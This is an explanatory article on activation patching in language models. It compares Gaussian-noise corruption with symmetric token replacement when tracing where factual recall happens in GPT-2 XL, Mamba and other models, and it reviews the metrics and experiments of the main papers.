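# Gaussian noise versus token replacement in locating factual recall in language models

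## How does restoring activations show where a fact is recalled?

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network matter for a particular output. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. The researcher then runs the network on a second input and overwrites some of its activations with the saved values. If the output changes a lot, the overwritten part mattered. A language model given "The Eiffel Tower is in" will usually continue with "Paris", and patching can help find which parts of the model recall the city from the tower's name.

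In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) damaged the input with random noise and traced factual recall to MLP components in the model's middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced the subject with another real one instead of adding noise, and the peak in the middle layers became much weaker. How much of the 2022 finding still holds with this change depends on what the procedure measures.

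### Inside the model

The models in these experiments are all transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard design for large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokenizers often split a name like "Eiffel" into several tokens, but for now we can treat each word as one token, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" has five. The subject of the fact is "The Eiffel Tower", and "Tower" is the last subject token.

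The model first replaces each token with a vector (a long list of numbers) called its embedding, and adds information about the token's position. Each position then has its own vector, called the residual stream, which every layer of the model adds to.

Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention moves information between positions. At "in", an attention layer forms a weighted mix of what the streams hold at all five positions and adds the result to the stream at "in". It only works backwards, so "Tower" can receive information from "Eiffel" and never from "is". An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that works on one position at a time and receives nothing directly from the others. Following Meng and colleagues, we can describe what one layer does to the stream at a single position with the equation

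$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ is what attention adds and $m^{(l)}$ is what the MLP adds. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in which both teams looked for the peak, stacks 48 of these layers.

After the last layer, the model converts only the vector at the final position, here "in", into a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the total, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Paris" is 2 above the logit for "Rome", "Paris" is *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, whatever the other logits are.

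So the model gives its answer at "in", a few positions after the tokens that identify the landmark, and attention has to carry information from those tokens to "in". The model could look up the city before that transfer, after it, or partly before and partly after. In each case the information goes through the residual stream, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition is the only channel between components at different layers and positions. Overwriting the stream at one place therefore makes every component that takes its input from there compute with the new value.

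### The three runs

The procedure needs three passes through the model.

1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the activations at every layer and position, and notes how probable the model makes "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher damages the subject and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. "Paris" loses most of its probability.
3. In the patched run, the researcher starts from the damaged prompt again and, at one chosen layer and position, overwrites the activation with its value from the clean run. The remaining computation goes ahead without further interference.

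If the patched run produces "Paris" again, the restored activation carried enough of the information that the damage destroyed. The researcher repeats this for every layer and position, 240 times for five tokens and 48 layers, and plots the results as a grid. Two corners of the grid are predictable. Restoring the embedding of "in" does nothing, because it was never damaged. Restoring the final-layer state at "in" brings the answer back completely, because the model computes its output from that vector alone. The interesting cells lie between these corners, especially at the subject.

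If restoring the state at "Tower" after the tenth layer has a large effect, that position holds enough information by then to bring back "Paris". The effect doesn't show which layer added the information, because the restored state contains everything the first ten layers added there in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component patched late has already received clean input from everything before it. Researchers can narrow down the source by restoring only what the MLP added, or only what attention added, and leaving the rest of the sum corrupted.

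### Measuring the effect

Suppose the three runs give these (invented) numbers.

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 10 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Corrupted | 11 | 13 | −2 | 0.05 |
| Patched | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0.34 |

The total effect is how much the answer's probability drops from the clean run to the corrupted run, here 0.63 − 0.05 = 0.58. The indirect effect of the restored activation is how much the answer's probability rises from the corrupted run to the patched run, here 0.34 − 0.05 = 0.29. Meng and colleagues use these definitions and average the indirect effect over many prompts to get the average indirect effect (AIE).

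The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one: 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run, 1 in the patched run. Zhang and Nanda put it on a common scale by dividing what the patch restored by what the corruption took away:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = 0.5$$

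A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. The value can also be negative, which means restoring the component moved the model further from the right answer.

The argument for using the logit difference is that each component of a transformer adds a vector to the residual stream, which translates fairly directly into adding some amount to the logits. The same addition can change a probability by very little or a great deal, depending on where the probability started. Subtracting the wrong answer's logit also cancels whatever raises "Paris" and "Rome" equally, such as a component that raises the names of all cities. In the table, the patch repaired half the damage by both measures, but in real models the two measures often give different results.

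### Enough to restore, or needed to keep?

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether those activations are enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. Researchers can also copy a corrupted activation into the clean run and check whether "Paris" disappears, which tests whether the model needs that activation. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, a confusing name here because it need not involve random noise. When the inserted value comes from another input in the dataset, the method is usually called resample ablation.

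The two directions of patching need not produce the same map. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a toy circuit of three components, A, B and C, in which only C connects to the output.

Suppose a component C works only if components A and B are both intact, as in an AND gate. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't recover the answer, because B is still corrupted, and restoring B alone fails for the same reason. A researcher who restores one component at a time therefore finds C but misses A and B. Breaking any one of the three in a clean run destroys the answer, so that test finds them all.

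Now suppose C works if either A or B is intact, like an OR gate. Restoring either one is enough, so restoration finds the whole circuit. Breaking either one alone in a clean run has no effect because the other is still intact. A researcher who only breaks components one at a time would find C but conclude that A and B are irrelevant.

Heimersheim and Nanda also give a hypothetical example that is closer to recalling a fact. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which responds to the two words together. With random words as the corrupted prompt, breaking one part at a time identifies the head, the neuron and both embeddings, while restoring one part at a time identifies only the neuron. Multi-token subjects plausibly work a bit like this. If so, restoring single activations will tend to miss the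 steps that combine the tokens of the name.

OR gates have counterparts in real models too. Some attention heads take over when another head fails, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths for different functions that the task requires. They add an ADDER gate, which sums separate contributions from its inputs, and argue that patching in either direction recovers it in full. Researchers need both directions to recover AND and OR gates, but most work on finding circuits uses only noising.

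Meng and colleagues mapped factual recall by restoring clean activations, as did Zhang and Nanda. Their disagreement is therefore about which restored activations are enough to recover a fact. Zhang and Nanda leave to future work the comparison in the opposite direction, which would insert corrupted activations into a clean run.

### How to damage the subject

The older way to make a corrupted run is to change a word. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) took the idea from a branch of causal inference that separates the effect a treatment has through an intermediate variable from the rest of its effect. The paper uses an example that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the illness. In a language model, the treatment is an edit to the text,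 and the intermediate variable is a neuron or an attention head.

They studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a component's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set that component to the value it takes with "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. In a related test, which swapped "she" for "he" in sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of changing all of them.

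In 2022, Meng and colleagues built on this work. They put activations from the original sentence into the corrupted one, the reverse of what Vig and colleagues had done, and they used noise instead of an edited word to corrupt it. Noise is mostly a convenience, since it can be added automatically and researchers don't have to find a well-matched replacement for every subject.

Gaussian noise corruption (GN) keeps the words "The Eiffel Tower" but adds normally distributed random numbers to the embeddings of those tokens. The noise usually has three times the standard deviation of embeddings over ordinary text. The corrupted prompt has no particular wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda had to use "Rome" from the swapped prompt to compute a logit difference.

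Symmetric token replacement (STR) swaps the subject for another real one with the same number of tokens but a different answer. For example, replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" gives the model an ordinary prompt whose correct answer is "Rome".

This choice determines what patching can find, because restoring an activation has an effect only if the activation differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If the other prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching finds the parts of the model that process the landmark and recall its city. If the other prompt is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching finds the parts that represent the language. It may miss the parts that recall the fact, however much the model relies on them, because their activations may be the same in both runs. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country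 of" isolates the step that selects which attribute of the Colosseum to recall.

Researchers choose how the two runs differ when they swap in another subject, but with noise the difference is whatever the random numbers happen to destroy. Meng and colleagues recognised that their maps depend on how the input is corrupted, and they tested some alternatives. They drew the noise from other distributions and also extended it to the token after the subject. The early peak stayed at the last subject token, with somewhat smaller effects. These alternatives all still used noise, so the tests could not show what the map would look like if another real landmark replaced the tower.

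## What did causal tracing find with Gaussian noise?

The 2022 work includes a few maps made with another real subject. In its first version, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL a sentence about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. They then overwrote one hidden state at a time (the residual stream at one position after one layer) with its value from a sentence about the soccer player Megan Rapinoe. At some places, copying a single state was enough to change the predicted sport from basketball to soccer. These places formed two groups, one at the last token of O'Neal's name and the other at the end of the prompt.

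This map covers one pair of athletes. Meng and colleagues turned to Gaussian noise and averaged results across 1,000 prompts to test whether the pattern held for facts in general. Their claim about where models recall facts is based mainly on those averages.

### A thousand known facts

The prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built from facts in Wikidata. Each record has a sentence template, such as one ending in "plays the sport of", and a subject to put in it. Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL continue each sentence, always taking the most probable next token, and kept the text if the model named the correct answer before any other capitalised word. Everything before the answer became the prompt. For example, if the model continued "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "the heart of Paris", the prompt would be "The Eiffel Tower is in the heart of".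 They then drew 1,000 of these prompts at random.

GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 27.0%. The average can be this low for facts the model is supposed to know because the selection only required the correct answer to be the most probable next token. An answer that starts at 5% can lose at most 5 percentage points, so the prompts on which the model was confident contribute most of the average measured effect.

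For the corrupted run, Meng and colleagues added noise of $3\sigma_t$ to every token in the subject, where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of token embeddings. They repeated this with ten draws of noise for each prompt, which makes the result depend less on any single draw.

The noise cut the average probability of the answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. It leaves the rest of the prompt intact, which is sometimes enough for a guess, so the remaining 8.47% need not mean that some subjects were still recognisable. In one published example, the model seems to predict that a musician plays the piano mostly from the word "performing".

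### Two places where restoration works

Meng and colleagues next restored one hidden state at a time, each at a single position and layer. At the last subject token, the average effect was largest at layer 15 (counting from 0), where restoring one state raised the answer's probability by 8.7 percentage points, a little under half of the total effect. The model doesn't produce the answer at this position, and more than thirty layers remain after layer 15. Meng and colleagues called this region the early site.

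They also found large effects in late layers at the last token of the prompt, the late site. This didn't surprise them, since the model computes its output from that position. The early site was the new discovery. The 95% confidence intervals around the averages clearly separate both peaks from their surroundings.

An early site at the last subject token makes sense, because that is the first position that can combine information from the whole name. Restoring the state there could bring back "Paris" because the state already contains the city, or because it contains only the landmark's identity, which later layers use to look up the city. Meng and colleagues restored the MLP and attention outputs separately to narrow down the explanation.

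Restoring the output of one MLP or one attention layer had almost no effect. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" took this as a sign that the decisive information builds up over several layers, and restored ten adjacent layers together. Each window runs from four layers below the plotted layer to five above it.

| Restored from the clean run | Place | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
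| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, layers 13 to 22 | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, layers 28 to 37 | about 8 points |

At the last subject token, the MLPs had about four times the effect of attention. At the end of the prompt, attention dominated, and its effect was larger than the MLPs' effect at the last subject token. The 8-point figure comes from the appendix, where restoring the attention outputs raises the probability of the answer to 16.5%.

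Another number in the appendix is inconsistent. Meng and colleagues write that restoring the hidden state around layer 15 raises the answer's probability to 15.0%, but adding 8.7 points to 8.47% gives about 17.2%. They report the same 15.0% for the MLP window, where it matches the effect of 6.6 points, so they probably used the MLP figure in both places.

The ratio of 6.6 to 8.7, about three quarters, does not measure how much of the hidden state's content comes from MLPs. The MLP window leaves out the attention outputs and everything from before layer 13 that the hidden state contains, and it continues to layer 22. Restoring several layers together can also have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, as Zhang and Nanda later found.

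The averages also obscure how much the best layer varies from prompt to prompt. When Meng and colleagues chose the best single state at the last subject token separately for each prompt, the answer's probability rose to 19.5% on average, an effect of about 11 points. Choosing the best MLP window for each prompt raised it to 23.6%, most of the way back to the original 27.0%. Some of this gain is an artefact, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. But if facts peak at different layers, averaging also flattens the peaks, and a curve centred on layer 17 may not describe any particular fact well.

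### Freezing the MLPs

Restoring the clean outputs of a window of middle MLPs helps bring back the answer, but this doesn't show how those MLPs would respond to a clean state from a lower layer, which is what matters if they perform the lookup.

Meng and colleagues tested this by blocking the MLPs' response:

1. They recorded the output of every MLP at the last subject token in the corrupted run.
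2. They started another corrupted run and restored one clean hidden state at that token.
3. They let the rest of the computation continue, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values.
4. They compared the effect on the answer with the effect of the same restoration when the MLPs could respond normally.

Suppose we restore the state at "Tower" after layer 5. In an ordinary patched run, the later MLPs at "Tower" receive a state that identifies the landmark and can add information about it. In the frozen run, they add only what they added when noise corrupted the name. If the model still predicted "Paris", the layer 5 state would have been enough without new information from those MLPs.

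For states in the lowest layers, the effect mostly disappeared, so those states needed the later MLPs to bring back the answer. For states in the higher layers, freezing made little difference, so the MLPs at that token had already done their useful work. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in between turn a representation of the subject into information about it. In their terms, the low-layer state is a key and the high-layer state is the value stored under it. They put the start of the transition from key to value at roughly layer 18.

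The frozen and ordinary effects must converge towards the top of the model whatever the MLPs do, because a higher restored layer leaves fewer MLPs above it to freeze. The evidence about the MLPs is therefore how much of the effect freezing removes at low layers, and the layer at which the gap closes. If the last ten MLPs had produced most of the effect at "Tower", for instance, freezing them would still have reduced the effect of restoring a state at layer 30.

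The frozen MLPs also keep adding the vectors they computed from a noisy subject, and those vectors may push the model away from the answer. The loss at low layers could therefore combine a missing lookup with interference from wrong outputs, and the experiment can't separate the two. I would be surprised if interference explained all of the loss, but testing this would require a different replacement for the MLP outputs.

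### Three claims in one hypothesis

From these results Meng and colleagues built a hypothesis about factual recall with three parts:

1. MLPs retrieve the fact, and attention later copies it to the end of the prompt.
2. The retrieval happens in a range of middle layers, whose outputs add up.
3. It happens while the model processes the last token of the subject.

The parts are logically separate, and the evidence for them differs. The third has the most direct support, because restoring a single hidden state is enough to reveal the early site. The first depends on the freezing experiment and on the contrast between 6.6 and 1.6 points, which was visible only with windows of layers. The second is the least precise, because a window of ten layers covers about a fifth of GPT-2 XL. A peak centred on layer 17 therefore points to a broad region rather than a single layer.

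Meng and colleagues also proposed that the order of the middle layers has no special importance, so any middle-layer MLP could store any fact. They drew on earlier work by other researchers, who exchanged layers of a transformer and saw little change in its behaviour. Causal tracing gives no direct evidence for this proposal.

On their project page, Meng and colleagues locate factual associations in "MLP module parameters", the weights that the model learned in training. Causal tracing overwrites activations and doesn't change the weights. It can suggest that the middle MLPs matter when the model recalls a fact, but a claim about what their weights store needs other evidence. Meng and colleagues sought that evidence by editing the weights directly.

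### Names that break the pattern

Some subjects don't fit the third claim. When GPT-2 XL recalls that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, the decisive states are at "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly matters. When it recalls where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive word is "Madame". For the maker of Windows Media Player, it is "Windows", though some of the information also seems to pass through attention at "Media". But the last letter of "NTFS" is decisive when the model recalls that Microsoft developed that file system, even though the name is an acronym.

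A plausible explanation is that the model doesn't always need the whole name. "Mitsubishi" already suggests Japan, and "Windows" suggests Microsoft, so the model can retrieve something useful at that word, before processing the rest. If so, the lookup happens at the first token where the name is informative enough, which for many names is the last one.

Meng and colleagues also show a case in which the last subject token has only a weak effect and no other token in the name has a strong one. They present these examples as departures from a typical pattern but don't report how many of the 1,000 prompts depart from it. The averages show that the last subject token matters more than other subject tokens overall, but not how reliably this holds for a single fact.

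### Other models and another method

Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern to GPT-2 XL's when they repeated the tracing on GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters, 44 layers). They adjusted the noise to the size of each model's embeddings and removed prompts for which the larger model would have given a different answer. Both models had an early site at the last subject token, where MLPs played a large role, and attention dominated at the end of the prompt. Two smaller models, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, also had strong MLP effects at the early site, though the peak layer varied between models.

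Attention was more visible at the early site in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, especially in the first layers. Meng and colleagues offer two explanations. Attention may play a larger part in storing facts in these models, which would weaken the first claim. Or the models may have to combine the parts of a name within a layer or two because they have fewer layers, which would leave the claim intact. The traces alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

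In GPT-NeoX, restoring hidden states before the last subject token lowered the probability of the answer on average. In the smaller models, restoring them had weak effects.

Meng and colleagues also applied integrated gradients to the same example prompts. This method estimates how much each internal state contributes to an output by adding up the output's sensitivity to that state over many small steps. They used 50 steps and got scattered maps that highlighted neither the last subject token nor the middle MLPs. They argue that the method is too sensitive to local features to show the larger structure. That may be right, since a gradient describes small changes and restoration makes a large one. Still, this comparison does not independently support the early site.

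### Changing the noise

Meng and colleagues tested robustness by varying both the amount of noise and its distribution. The standard deviations below are in units of $\sigma_t$. For uniform noise, the standard deviation is $3\sigma_t/\sqrt{3}$ because the values are spread evenly between $-3\sigma_t$ and $3\sigma_t$.

| Noise | Standard deviation | Total effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, the standard choice | 3 | 18.6 points |
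| Uniform between −3 and 3 | about 1.7 | Smaller, but large enough to trace |
| Gaussian with the embeddings' own mean and covariance | about 1 on average | Smaller, but large enough to trace |
| Gaussian with one standard deviation | 1 | Very small |

With noise of one standard deviation, the corrupted run stayed close to the clean run, so there was little damage for a restored activation to repair. Meng and colleagues could barely detect any indirect effects. Three standard deviations is the usual choice partly because it creates a gap between the runs that is wide enough to measure.

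But the amount of noise can't be the whole explanation. Noise with the embeddings' own mean and covariance has roughly the same spread as ordinary noise of one standard deviation, yet it did enough damage for tracing. Unlike ordinary noise, it has a nonzero mean and varies most along the directions in which real embeddings vary most. This suggests that the direction of the noise matters as well as its size, although Meng and colleagues didn't test the two separately.

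Heimersheim and Nanda make the stronger claim that the success of noise corruption is "highly sensitive" to the noise level, and that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the correct answer. They credit this finding to Zhang and Nanda. But Zhang and Nanda, in the January 2024 version of their paper, use three standard deviations throughout and report no comparison of noise levels.

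The published evidence, in Appendix B.4 of Meng and colleagues' paper, supports a weaker conclusion. Cutting the noise to a third removed most of the total effect. The appendix has no result for Gaussian noise slightly below three standard deviations. Uniform noise with a spread of about 1.7 still did enough damage for tracing. Individual prompts may well be more sensitive than the average.

In the standard procedure, the last subject token is also the last token that receives noise, so it might stand out only for that reason. Another test ruled this out by extending the noise to the following token. The early site didn't move, and the MLPs there kept their large effect. The effects were somewhat smaller, which Meng and colleagues attribute to the model having more trouble reading the relation between subject and answer.

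None of these tests replaced the subject with another real one. The map for O'Neal and Rapinoe suggests that an early site can appear without noise, but a single pair can't show how strong the site is on average or how much of it comes from the MLPs.

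## What changes when the subject is swapped for another real one?

In a 2024 ICLR paper, Zhang and Nanda compared the two corruptions on 145 pairs of facts. They restored the same MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL once after adding noise to the subject and once after swapping it for the other subject in the pair.

### The paired facts

The two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. These are four of the pairs:

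| First subject | Second subject | Rest of the prompt | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower | Kinkakuji Temple | is in the city of | Paris, Kyoto |
| Honus Wagner | Don Shula | professionally plays the sport of | baseball, football |
| Wii MotionPlus | Chromebook Pixel | is developed by | Nintendo, Google |
| Schreckhorn | Afghanistan | belongs to the continent of | Europe, Asia |

The two names must have the same number of tokens because patching copies an activation from one prompt to the same position in the other. If both names end at the same position, patching copies the activation at "Tower" to "Temple", the last token of the other subject.

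The two subjects in a swap can be different kinds of thing. The Schreckhorn is a mountain and Afghanistan is a country, so the activations in the two runs can differ in more than the information about the continent. A swap therefore doesn't always isolate a single fact.

Zhang and Nanda took all the prompts from CounterFact and from the known facts that Meng and colleagues used for causal tracing. They used each pair of prompts in both directions, so the Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean prompt in one comparison and the corrupted prompt in another. This gives 290 comparisons under symmetric token replacement (STR).

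GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers in this dataset an average probability of 49.0%. (The main text calls this figure accuracy, but the appendix lists it as a probability.) The average was 27.0% for the 1,000 prompts in the 2022 work, so the model recalls the paired facts better, which leaves more room for an effect in percentage points. For this reason, the right baseline for the new STR results is Zhang and Nanda's own run of Gaussian noise corruption (GN) on the paired facts, rather than the old noise results.

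### A much weaker peak

In the main experiment, Zhang and Nanda restored five adjacent MLP outputs at the last subject token, moved this window through the layers, and measured the effect at each step using probability and logit difference.

Under GN, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which reproduces the 2022 result on a different selection of facts and with a window half as wide. Under STR, the same measurement showed no salient peak there with either metric. When Zhang and Nanda tried other window sizes, the GN peak was two to five times as high as the STR peak. Restoring one MLP at a time produced a weak peak at best under either corruption, so GN and STR differ mostly when a window of layers is restored.

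Both curves are also high when the five-layer window is centred on layer 0, 1 or 2 and so includes the first MLP. Zhang and Nanda attribute this to that MLP's large influence on GPT-2's output whatever the task. These points are weak evidence about factual recall, and Zhang and Nanda leave them out of the comparison.

In GPT-2 Large, the effects were again more concentrated in the early-to-middle MLPs under GN than under STR, with windows of both three and five. The model also recalls the paired facts fairly well, giving the correct answer an average probability of 41.1%. But it comes from the same family as GPT-2 XL, so it adds only a little evidence that the disparity is general.

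When the metric is logit difference, the gap between clean and corrupted runs is probably at least about twice as large with STR as with noise. In the clean runs, the logit of the correct answer is on average 6.85 above the logit of the other subject's answer. Each prompt also serves as the corrupted prompt for its partner, so the average in the STR corrupted runs must be −6.85, and the two runs are 13.7 logits apart. Noise has no particular tendency to raise the logit of "Kyoto" above that of "Paris", so the logit difference after noise is probably around zero or higher, which would put those runs at most about 6.85 apart.

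Zhang and Nanda divide each effect by the distance between the runs, so a patch that improves the logit difference by 1 would score about 0.07 under STR but at least 0.15 under GN. If this guess about the noisy runs is right, the difference in scale could explain a factor of two, but not a factor of five. It also doesn't explain why the STR peak hardly stands out from the rest of its curve, because a change of scale would lower the whole curve in proportion.

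In Zhang and Nanda's experiment, the two corruptions give different maps, and more evidence is needed to decide which is closer to how the model recalls facts. They don't conclude that the GN peak is inflated, let alone an illusion. But the claim that retrieval happens in a particular range of middle layers now looks less secure, since its main support was a peak that depends heavily on the corruption.

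### More weight on the last token

The same experiments also produced a result that favours the 2022 hypothesis. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every position in the prompt, again in windows of five. They summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and compared the total with the effects at the middle subject tokens, those between the first and the last.

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
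|---|---|---|
| STR | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| GN | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Zhang and Nanda report these ratios to show that probability puts more weight on the last subject token than logit difference does. The ratios also show that STR gives the last subject token more weight, relative to the middle ones, than GN does. The STR ratio is about 2.5 times the GN ratio in probability and 1.6 times in logit difference. Under GN, the middle tokens have a larger effect than the last subject token when the metric is logit difference.

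This is compatible with a lower peak under STR, because the ratio only describes how the effect is distributed between tokens. Suppose the swap halved the total effect at the last subject token compared with noise. For the probability ratio to rise from 1.74 to 4.33, the effect at the middle tokens would have to fall to about a fifth of its value under noise. Both effects would be smaller, but the last subject token would have a larger share of their sum.

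So the result supports the claim that the last subject token is special, and the swap gives stronger evidence for this than noise does. It doesn't support the claim about middle layers, because the sums run over all layers, including the first few, where the first MLP has a large effect for reasons unrelated to facts. A high ratio could partly reflect the model having to process the last word of the name correctly before recalling any facts. A sum starting at layer 3 or later would be more informative, but Zhang and Nanda don't report one.

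They give these numbers only for GPT-2 XL. For GPT-J, they confirm that probability favours the last subject token more than logit difference does, but give no ratios for comparing the corruptions.

### Arithmetic reverses the difference

Noise produces sharper peaks than a swap in the factual-recall maps, but Zhang and Nanda found an exception when they tested GPT-J on arithmetic.

Each prompt contained two solved problems and a third without its answer. The numbers ran from 1 to 250 for addition and subtraction. For multiplication they ran from 1 to 23, because the tokenizer splits large numbers into several tokens. Zhang and Nanda drew 200 prompts and discarded those that GPT-J got wrong. They then added noise to the two numbers in the last problem or replaced them with other random numbers from the same range.

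Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP at a time, at the last token of the prompt. On addition and subtraction, the effects were up to four times more concentrated under symmetric token replacement than under Gaussian noise. On multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same result. They conclude that patching can depend on the corruption "in a rather unpredictable way".

The arithmetic test differs from the factual-recall test in using another model and single layers instead of windows. Its results are also for the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, rather than for the tokens that the researchers damaged. Any of these differences could contribute to the reversal. Still, the test rules out a simple correction, such as dividing every peak found with noise by three.

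A third metric shows how large the reversal can become. Stolfo and colleagues, whose work on arithmetic Zhang and Nanda were following, had scored each patch with

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P_{\text{patched}}(r)-P_{\text{corrupted}}(r)}{P_{\text{corrupted}}(r)}+\frac{P_{\text{corrupted}}(r')-P_{\text{patched}}(r')}{P_{\text{patched}}(r')}\right]$$

where $r$ is the answer to the original problem and $r'$ is the answer to the replacement. With this score, Zhang and Nanda found an extremely pronounced peak under STR. They traced it to the first denominator. After a swap, the model gives the original answer almost no probability, so even a modest gain becomes huge when divided by it. If a patch raises the answer from 0.1% to 10.1%, for example, the first fraction is 100. If it raises the answer from 10% to 20%, which is the same gain in percentage points, the fraction is 1. Noise usually leaves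 more probability on the original answer, so this metric magnifies its effects much less.

### A subject swap without noise

Zhang and Nanda restored only MLP outputs in their factual-recall tests, not the whole residual stream, where the early site had been easiest to see in 2022. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) restored the whole residual stream with a subject swap in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*. Bau also co-wrote the 2022 work.

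Mamba is a language model that uses recurrent blocks instead of the transformer's attention and MLP layers. Each block adds a vector to the residual stream, as a transformer layer does. One path in the block brings in information from earlier tokens, much like attention, and a second path, the gate, controls how much of it gets through. Sharma and colleagues studied Mamba-2.8b and compared it with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of about the same size.

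They drew 400 facts from six relations, including the city of a landmark, the sport of an athlete and the headquarters of a company. For each fact, they randomly picked another subject from the same relation with a different answer. "Michael Jordan" might become "Pelé", which changes the answer from basketball to soccer. They don't mention matching the lengths of the names, so this is a looser swap than STR. They measured how much of the lost probability each restored state recovered, with 0 for none and 1 for all.

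Restoring the residual stream in Mamba still had a strong effect at the early site, which is the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers. It also had a strong effect at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Restoring the state at the last subject token worked well up to about layer 46 and did almost nothing after that. At the last token of the prompt, the effect jumped to 1 after the same layer.

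This extends the O'Neal and Rapinoe map from one pair of athletes to 400 facts and a different architecture, and is good evidence that noise doesn't create the early site. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the site comes from processing text in order, since the model can't identify the whole subject and retrieve facts about it until the end of the name. If so, other models that process text from left to right should have the site too.

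But a strong effect in the residual stream doesn't show which component looks up the fact, so the result for Pythia's separate components is more relevant to the dispute.

Sharma and colleagues restored Pythia's MLP and attention outputs in windows of ten layers, because restoring a single layer "barely shows visible patterns". They report that restoring the MLP outputs had effects at the early site but not at the late site. This matches the pattern Meng and colleagues had described, but without the use of noise. The appendix presents these results only as plots, so there is no exact number to compare with the 6.6 points from the 2022 work.

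The Pythia result is compatible with the weak STR peak in GPT-2 XL. A peak two to five times lower than another can still be visible on its own scale, especially with wider windows. Sharma and colleagues showed that an early MLP site can appear after a swap, but they ran no noise condition, so they couldn't compare its size with the peak GN would produce in Pythia.

No component of Mamba works only at the early site. The combined output of its blocks had strong effects at both sites, while the path that brings in earlier tokens mattered only at the late one. The gate had more effect at the early site, but even there the effect was very weak.

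Sharma and colleagues also repeated the 2022 work's freezing experiment at the last subject token, using frozen values from the swapped prompt. In Mamba, before about layer 27, blocking any of the three contributions removed much of the effect, and blocking the combined output removed the most. So an early state can restore the answer only if later blocks at the same token respond to it.

Interference is still a problem after the swap. The frozen contributions now come from a sentence about Pelé, so they may push the model towards soccer.

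### Newer models, mostly with noise

Researchers have since traced factual recall in many newer models, but often with noise alone. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) examined 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They traced 100 correctly completed facts using noise of three standard deviations. The GPT and LLaMA models had the familiar early MLP effects at the last subject token. In Qwen, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention mattered more than the MLPs.

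Choe and colleagues' follow-up tests on Qwen were mixed. Putting corrupted values back into the early attention layers hardly reduced the effect of a restored state, which is odd if those layers matter most. They argue that this test doesn't suppress attention well enough. When they set the outputs of five adjacent layers to zero instead, the results again pointed to early attention.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a somewhat different account of Qwen. It compares ordinary language models with masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Noise tracing showed an early site at the last subject token in all four models it covers, with MLPs carrying most of the effect. In Qwen, attention also contributed early, but less than the MLPs. The two studies differ on which component contributes most in Qwen, even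 though both used noise.

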